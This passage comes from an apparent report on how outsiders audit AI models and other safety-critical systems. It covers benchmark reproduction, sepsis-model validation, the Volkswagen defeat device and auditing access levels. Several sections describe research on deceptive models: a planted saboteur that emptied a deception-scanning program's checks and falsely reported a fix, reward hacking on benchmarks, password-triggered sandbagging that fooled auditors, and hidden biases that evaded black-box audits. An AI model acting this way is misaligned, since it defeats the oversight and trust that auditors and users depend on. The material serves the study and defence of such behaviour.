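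Shared training methods also seem to matter. When two models on Hugging Face were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they had the same architecture or came from the same company. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that an unconventional architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) provides the clearest evidence on shared data. It covers 82 image classifiers and compares a standard one with others that differ from it more and more. Changing only the random starting weights had the least effect on which photographs a classifier got wrong. Changing the training settings had more, followed by the architecture, the training objective and finally the data. The pairs with the least similar errors tended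 to differ in both objective and data, so the study doesn't fully separate the effects of those two.

This kind of evidence is harder to get for commercial language models, because outsiders can't change one ingredient and retrain them. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that a correlation between finished models could result from similar training text, awkward questions or errors in the answer key.

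### Making the second model different

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested whether it helps to have models write the same specification in two different formal languages. Tieman and Markou looked for a sign of difference between models that an outsider could measure without seeing inside them. They ran pairs of models' ordinary written answers through a file compressor, which saves more space when two texts share patterns, and adjusted for the characters used.

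| Source of difference | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers from one model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | Thirty answers had a typical error 1.7 percent lower than one answer |
| Different companies | Chen | Error correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.53 within a company |
| Different architectures | Kim and colleagues | Same wrong option about 8 percentage points less often |
| Five models of similar accuracy | Fortuna and Bertalanič | Error 6.6 percent lower than for teams of one model, but never lower than the best model's |
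| Different training objective and data | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues | Two classifiers scoring 76.5 and 75.5 percent reached 83.4 percent together |
| Two formal languages | *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* | Identical errors fell from 25.2 to 21.9 percent on one benchmark and from 10.1 to 5.7 on another |
| Choosing pairs whose writing has the least similar patterns | Tieman and Markou | Shared failure beyond chance fell from 0.167 to 0.086 |

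The studies use different measures, so the table is not a strict ranking. Still, a second model from a different company adds little for that reason alone, while one trained on different data and with different objectives can add a lot. Tieman and Markou found a correlation among existing models, and they leave open whether groups chosen this way would perform better.

For the request filter, the second team should start from a different base model and collect its own examples. The developer adapted a Claude model. If the second team did too, both filters could inherit the same blind spots, even if their examples were entirely different. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this source of correlated errors.

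The second team should probably use the same definition of a bad request as the first, though. Otherwise, the auditor could not tell whether a disagreement came from an error or from a difference in policy. As with a shared specification, however, comparing the filters can't reveal a flaw in the definition itself.

### Disagreements as a list of inputs to examine

As in back-to-back testing of ordinary programs, the auditor can use the requests on which the two filters disagree as a reading list.

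Suppose the auditor has 100,000 real, unlabelled requests, of which 1,000 are bad. Each filter misses 5 percent of the bad requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, and the correlation between the two filters is 0.5 for each kind of error. The filters will disagree on about 540 requests. A is wrong on about 270 of these, having let through 24 bad requests and blocked 246 harmless ones. In a random sample of 540 requests, the auditor would expect to find about three harmless requests that A blocked and probably no bad ones that it let through.

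The reading list is only this good if B is about as accurate as A. In the Colombian law test, at least one model was right and another wrong on 205 of the 305 questions, mostly because weaker models made mistakes. Those 205 include 24 of the 29 questions that Gemini got wrong, but a reviewer who read them all would find a Gemini error in only 12 percent, hardly more than the 10 percent in the test as a whole.

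Disagreement can also show which kinds of input are hard to judge. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes two models with different architectures that disagreed on 14.2 percent of test examples overall, but on 4.1 percent for one task and 26.8 percent for a more abstract one. If two request filters disagreed mostly about vaccine research, the developer might need to clarify its rules on that topic before retraining.

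The auditor can check the developer's labels in a similar way, by looking for examples where several outside models agree with each other but contradict the label. This could reveal the mislabelled requests that an exact re-run would copy. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), models that read images and text unanimously contradicted the answer key on 134 of 1,500 questions. The paper calls these only candidates for correction, because when two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time. A person still has to check them, which can be worthwhile. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a related method that fits a statistical model to many models' answers. Of the questions it flagged, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

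None of this will find the 26 bad requests in the example that both filters let through. Those are the most valuable to an attacker, because they would get through even if the developer installed both filters.

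## What do outsiders learn by repeating or extending the developer's tests?

An outsider can also test the request filter without changing it. Sharma and colleagues reported that a chatbot behind their filter refused over 95 percent of a set of jailbreak attempts. An auditor can check that figure by sending the same attempts to the same system, and can check whether it holds more widely by writing new attempts, perhaps in languages the developer never tried. Neither result means much to a customer until somebody confirms that the filter tested is the one the chatbot now uses.

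### What an exact repeat needs

A test score describes a whole arrangement of model, software and settings, so an auditor has to reproduce the arrangement to reproduce the score. That means matching

- the model version, since developers go on adjusting a model up to its release and often afterwards;
- the prompts, word for word, including any standing instructions the model receives before the question;
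- the surrounding software, often called a harness or scaffold, which sets what tools the model can use and what it remembers between steps;
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word and how long an answer may be;
- the scoring rules, including what counts as a correct answer.

Small differences can remain even then. According to *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026), the type of chip, the number of requests it handles at once and the numerical precision can all change a model's outputs enough to shift its test results. These changes come from rounding, which also causes differences when an auditor re-runs training.

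*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, describes how the Forum's members use outside testers. Testers rarely repeat everything. They usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a limit that would trigger extra precautions. Repeating tests often reveals mistakes in the original testing, unnoticed bias in the scoring methods, or a model whose answers change when the prompt is slightly reworded. The Forum gives no figures for how often this happens.

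### Why honest testers get different scores

On tests that are simple to run, outsiders' results tend to agree with the developer's. The research group Epoch AI tested eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and none of its scores differed significantly from the published ones. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7 percent and Epoch AI measured 84.5. But Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison would detect a score inflated by ten points but not one inflated by two.

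Scores differ much more when the model has to carry out a long task. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to work out the goal as well as reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the test-maker's standard harness. With OpenAI's harness it scored 99.9 percent, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Even with reasoning turned off, the model scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness.

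Both figures are accurate, but many news reports compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7 percent and 7.8 percent.

For a safety audit, the higher score is probably more useful, because OpenAI's harness relies on documented features that any customer can use, including someone misusing the model. A developer who tested for dangerous abilities in a bare harness could, in good faith, report a misleadingly low score.

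Sometimes an outsider's result differs from the developer's, but too many things have changed to identify the cause. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. When Epoch AI tested o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that the December model was a pre-release version and that the set of problems had also changed. An auditor would need to run the old model on the new problems, or the new model on the old ones, to tell how much each change mattered.

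### New questions and new patients

Outsiders who repeat a developer's test, even perfectly, still rely on the developer's choice of test. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, it repeated a test only to check its own set-up. Its staff ran the model themselves on cloud-based chips, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced the company's GPQA Diamond result (CAISI, 2026). They then ran tests that DeepSeek's report had left out, two of which were not public.

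DeepSeek's model scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025, slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It did worse than Claude on two non-public tests, scoring 44 percent to Claude's 60 on software and 46 percent to Claude's 63 on reasoning puzzles. The model was level with American models about two months old according to DeepSeek's own figures, but with one about eight months old according to CAISI's.

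CAISI's results don't show whether questions from the public tests leaked into the training data, DeepSeek reported the tests that suited its model, or the model is worse at the kind of work the other tests cover. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in how Chinese models compare, so it matters that its staff fixed their list of tests before seeing any results.

The best-known outside test of a medical model examined one that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, offered the model to hospitals, and hundreds in the United States used it. It scored every patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked its scores against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's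 hospital.

The Michigan team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The team found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent. It raised alerts on 6,971 patients, of whom about 12 percent had sepsis. Doctors had already caught most of the sepsis cases it flagged. Only 183 of those cases were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, whom an alert could have helped.

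Epic had not misreported its results, but it had defined sepsis differently from the University of Michigan team, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, although they sometimes miss it.

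A careful repeat of Epic's test would most likely have confirmed Epic's figure. The Michigan team learned something new because they asked whether the model warned doctors of anything they did not already know.

### What happened to the sepsis model

Other hospitals' results for the same model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients.

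Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

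Hospitals still need to check the new version locally. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts. At those settings, between 74 and 87 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. At Michigan, this excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases.

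By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 20 outside studies of five Epic models, including the original sepsis model.

| Epic model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies | Range across outside results |
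|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration model performed about as well in outside studies as Epic said it would. The other models fell short partly because of which patients the studies included. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients, and the third, on more than 200,000 older adults, found a figure of 0.82. Still, every pooled figure is below Epic's, and each model's results varied far more between sites than chance can explain.

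### How often anyone outside checks

Epic's models have had unusual scrutiny because so many university hospitals run them. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for published evidence on 173 AI products for reading medical images that were cleared for sale in Europe by March 2023. They found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66 percent of the products, up from 36 percent of 100 products in 2020. Of the 421 papers added since the 2020 review, 45 percent were independent of the vendor. European law requires makers to supply clinical evidence, but regulators don't publish it, so a hospital choosing a product often has only the papers to rely on.

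Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025 to a registered clinical trial. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and three of the trials measured what happened to patients, such as whether they died or had a stroke. The count suggests that few makers have tested more than accuracy. It doesn't show how many devices an outsider has checked, because it relies largely on trials mentioned in the FDA's summaries and leaves out studies that have no entry in the American trials register.

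### Is the tested version the one in use?

The same downloadable model can perform differently depending on which company runs it, because each company sets it up in its own way. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on the GPQA Diamond benchmark through 15 providers. The model scored about 80 percent through two of them and below 40 percent through two others. Some providers cut answers short, returned empty ones or passed on the wrong settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls faults at the provider the biggest source of error in such tests.

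When a model's weights are downloadable, an auditor can run a reference copy and compare each provider's version with it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* does this with a fixed set of tests and expresses each provider's accuracy as a percentage of the reference copy's. Outsiders can't make this comparison when the weights are secret, so they depend on the developer to say which version they are testing. That version may not be on sale. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra at one point listed a score of 11.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking test, up from an earlier 5.5 percent. TNW reports that the higher score came from a reasoning setting that customers could not buy.

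This problem was central to a dispute before the November 2026 American elections. Researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots the kinds of questions voters ask. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 percent contained errors that could cause a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude did worst, giving a wrong or outdated answer one time in three. In one case, it gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

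Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, which programmers use to connect Claude to their own software, and that some of Claude's key safeguards may therefore not have been active. The researchers replied that they had separately compared the interface with the website and got similar results.

The objection is reasonable in principle, because a company can give its website extra instructions that the developer interface lacks. But the website would have to be far more accurate to make up for a one-in-three error rate, and the only evidence NPR reports on this point goes against Anthropic. That evidence is the researchers' own internal study, and NPR doesn't give its size. Either side could settle the matter by asking the same questions through both the website and the developer interface on the same day and publishing each pair of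 answers.

A similar dispute arose in 2024, when Proof News tested chatbots on election questions and a Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because it had used the developer interface. Proof News replied in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that many apps and websites are built on these interfaces, so voters may be using them without knowing it. The chatbot's website and its developer interface are both products, and an audit report should state which one it covers.

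Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or software. They want findings to expire automatically once the conditions behind them no longer hold, and they want automated checks for changes between audits. Under their proposed second assurance level, AAL-2, auditors would also rely less on a company's own statements, including those about versions.

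### Cars that recognised the test

A component identical to the one on sale can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example. They passed American regulators' laboratory exhaust tests, in which the car's driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. The engineers drove through cities, over hills and along motorways with portable instruments in the boot. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat passed the standard laboratory test when the team ran it, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road,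 so clean diesel was possible.

The engineers published these results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested an updated car and found that it still polluted too much on the road. The regulator also changed the laboratory test to run one phase repeatedly. Emissions rose as the test went on, although the exhaust system was warm enough to work properly.

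Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars had software that cheated emissions tests, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, the software recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

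Repeating the official test would have produced a pass every time, even if an independent party had run it. The road test worked because the software's designers had not prepared for it. Surprise and variety are useful in tests of AI models for the same reason, since some models can detect when they are being tested, as a later section discusses.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the auditor has the right version, draws test requests at random from real use, and finds no failures at all. As with the sampled training segments, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent tests. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time satisfies

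(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in *n* tests can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A claim of 1 percent therefore takes 300 clean tests, one in a thousand takes 3,000, and one in a million takes three million. The figure of 4,600 demands given earlier for one in a thousand is higher because it is for 99 percent confidence. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor then needs about 475 tests to support the 1 percent claim. If the developer repairs the fault, the count starts again, because the repaired component is a new one.

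An auditor can easily run three million requests through a filter, but a person judging the answers at one minute each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Another model could judge them instead, but any mistakes it shared with the filter would be counted as successes.

Equipment that runs continuously is hard to test because of the time required, as Butler and Finelli argued about aircraft software in the early 1990s. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine and 34 years for 10,000 machines.

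Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what somebody who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should expect after a clean record. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, then after *n* clean tests the chance of getting through the next *m* without a failure is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

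With *n* and *m* both 300, this is almost exactly one half. A long failure-free record therefore gives only even odds of another equally long one. Someone with good prior reason to trust the component could be more confident, and Littlewood and Strigini considered whether sound engineering practice or experience with earlier systems could provide that reason. They concluded that such evidence helps, but not enough to support claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

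### Attackers choose their inputs

The rule of three assumes that users' inputs come from the same mixture as the auditor's test inputs. This is nearly true for one of the filter's two errors, blocking legitimate questions. Chemistry teachers don't try to get blocked, so a random sample of their questions gives a good estimate of how often the filter will block them.

People who want help with a weapon look for the rare prompts that a filter misses. Suppose an auditor tests a filter with three million harmful prompts and none get through, which supports a failure rate of at most about one in a million. At that rate, an attacker who automatically sends a million random prompts has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works. Real attackers do better than random because they keep whatever gets them closer and change the rest. Once they have a working prompt, they can share it.

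The failure rate on random prompts has little to do with how hard the filter is to break, so more random tests won't solve this. Auditors can instead hire skilled people to attack the filter, and report how much time and money the attackers used before they succeeded or gave up. The result applies only to attackers with similar skill and effort. Sharma and colleagues' volunteers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, but a thousand people trying to break a public chatbot could match that total in one evening.

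## What does deeper access let an auditor find?

The volunteers who attacked Sharma and colleagues' filter could only type requests and read the replies. With the filter's weights, they could have calculated which changes to a request would lower the score the filter gave it. With its training examples, they could have looked for subjects the examples didn't cover.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

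| Access | What the auditor gets | Checks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs for any input the auditor chooses | Standard tests, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error, attacks borrowed from other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | The weights, all internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Attacks calculated from the weights, study of the model's inner workings, further training to bring out hidden abilities |
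| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Checks of the data and methods, tests aimed at gaps in the developer's testing |

An auditor can have outside-the-box access with or without any other kind of access. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any calculation they like on a model but cannot copy its weights.

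Weights help an attacker mainly because they give the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the filter's score *s* changes as each part of the input *x* changes. For a small change *δ*,

*s*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *s*(*x*) + ∇*s*(*x*) · *δ*,

so the quickest way to lower the score is to move against the gradient ∇*s*. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An auditor who can only query an image classifier could estimate the gradient by nudging each number in turn, which takes about 150,000 queries for a single step. With the weights, one calculation costing about as much as a few queries gives the whole gradient.

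Text is harder to attack, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Attackers use the gradient to shortlist replacement words and then try them. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, came from calculations on downloadable ones.

Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries can turn up examples of pandering, but finding none proves little. Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a user seems conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, although the classifier may be too weak to detect it.

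*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box methods work on any type of model, carry less risk than stronger access, and give results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

### What queries alone can find

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this at a rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

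A difference that large matters to a customer choosing between the two, and measuring it didn't require the weights. Even the low figure isn't negligible. Gray Swan recommends aiming very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent that cheats on 0.8 percent of opportunities, independently each time, has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

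Auditors also need a way to detect the cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute, which runs similar tests, uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and flag rule-breaking. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

Queries can also locate a specific fault. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, so that a risk of 50 percent came out as about 27 percent. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or had an implausible jump at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

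GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, with access only to their predictions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, typically in about 16 minutes. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24 flawed models.

Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two unflawed neural networks, but this hardly helped. Its written formulas accounted for 95.1 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7 percent when it could only query the networks.

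False alarms were a bigger problem than access. GPT-6 Astra reported about 11 checkable problems per audit, and 60 percent of them failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described jumps that were real but small, while 15 percent of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A hospital would have to pay someone to sort through the reports.

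The stroke models were easy to query thoroughly, because each takes 25 facts about a patient and an auditor can invent thousands of patients at once. A language model accepts any text, so a fault can occur on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models to have a hidden bias. Five querying techniques never exposed it unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, but screening the training data identified planted examples.

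### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

Researchers can measure how well an audit works with an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in some models and auditors try to identify those models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran one at Anthropic to test the company's own audits.

Researchers instructed a version of Claude that knew a lot about Anthropic's internal work to sabotage that work. They then deleted the instructions from the resulting transcripts and trained three copies of the model on the edited transcripts. Two copies were trained on transcripts in which the model had been told to be subtle, and the third on transcripts in which it had been told to do as much damage as possible. The set also included two harmless models.

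An automated auditor called Petri then tested the models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, estimating the probability that a model was a saboteur at more than 97 percent for each saboteur and less than 50 percent for each harmless model. In one transcript, an engineer asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that scans AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's list of things to look for and reported that it had fixed it.

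Petri's own report flagged only the most destructive saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but Petri lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into a summary and average scores. Even the harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells, which helped to hide the sabotage.

Averages are bad at showing rare events. Suppose a model scores 2 out of 10 for bad behaviour on 2,080 transcripts and 9 on the other 20. Its average is 2.07, almost the same as the 2.00 of a model that never did anything serious. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

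The result is encouraging but limited. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote about its secret goal in its reasoning. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to catch them. Random guessing would sort five models correctly one time in 32. Because the auditor worked for the company, the game tested the method but gave no evidence of how an outsider would do.

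### Do tools that look inside the model help?

An Anthropic project suggested that deeper access helps auditors. In 2025 its researchers gave an AI agent a puzzle they had already given to four human teams, which was to find the secret goal of a model trained to conceal it. Three of the teams had succeeded. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to solving the puzzle. The researchers had developed the agent on the same puzzle, so it may do worse on others.

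Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a downloadable language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

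The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could always chat with the model it was auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time and ran 16 audits of each model with each tool. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
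| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the openings | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's transcripts and summaries | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

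The helper model was decisive because it tried many varied openings, while the agent on its own barely used the tools. The agent never used raw-text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, success rates were 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. This may explain why internal tools looked so valuable in the 2025 puzzle, because its model also learned its behaviour from documents, a method Sheshadri and colleagues took from it.

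One group of models had a hidden tendency to criticise AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits of one such model. Success rose to 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can label. It showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. With another white-box tool, which describes internal activity in words, the agent succeeded in 14 audits, but with each of two black-box tools it succeeded in 15.

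Other models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. White-box tools did not help the agent find this. Instead, the agent had the models write the user's messages, and they invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated staff of different companies. It succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 audits of another. A similar method would have helped Bowman, since one sabotaging model, when asked to continue a sentence beginning "The next time I'm deployed", wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic.

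The public chat page may not be enough for an audit. The best black-box tools control the exact text the model receives, including the markers that show who is speaking, and a company's public interface may not allow that.

The white-box results might also improve with a stronger agent. When the agent investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder turned up features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

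Internal access seems most useful when the auditor already has a question that the model won't answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to reveal which gender it had inferred for a user, while its middle layers showed strong signals for female.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities could reach the public with too few safeguards.

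In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team from the AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or hid their full ability. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless its input began with a secret password. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct answer, with it. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces rather than two.

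The red team gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to mislead the auditors. Oak also used double negatives.

The auditors, a team of three or four people, had the models' weights but were not allowed to train the models for the first 160 person-hours. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, which was not harmless, was fit to deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked genuine because it had learned them from a model that really was weak.

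The auditors also had deception probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, though doing so would have improved their verdicts somewhat.

In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full ability, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The same method helped to clear a harmless model, but the auditors also became less suspicious of Oak, which they had been right to suspect. In the end, two of their five verdicts were correct.

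The auditors ran out of time before training any model on the hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have caught Oak.

Training on one example restored the full ability of every model that was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on a correct example first and use the higher score, without proving sandbagging.

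The experiment tested only ten models, counting a trial round, with one team of auditors, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate. A password-locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for its own reasons. But the red team built its models to fool the auditors, and a model that learned to sandbag by accident during training might be easier to catch.

### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle software

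For conventional software, deeper access means reading the source code. Two teams can read the same company's code and reach different results, as happened with Toyota's electronic throttle. After many drivers complained that their cars had accelerated by themselves, the American road safety regulator NHTSA asked NASA to examine the throttle system. NASA published its software analysis as a 134-page appendix to its report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*.

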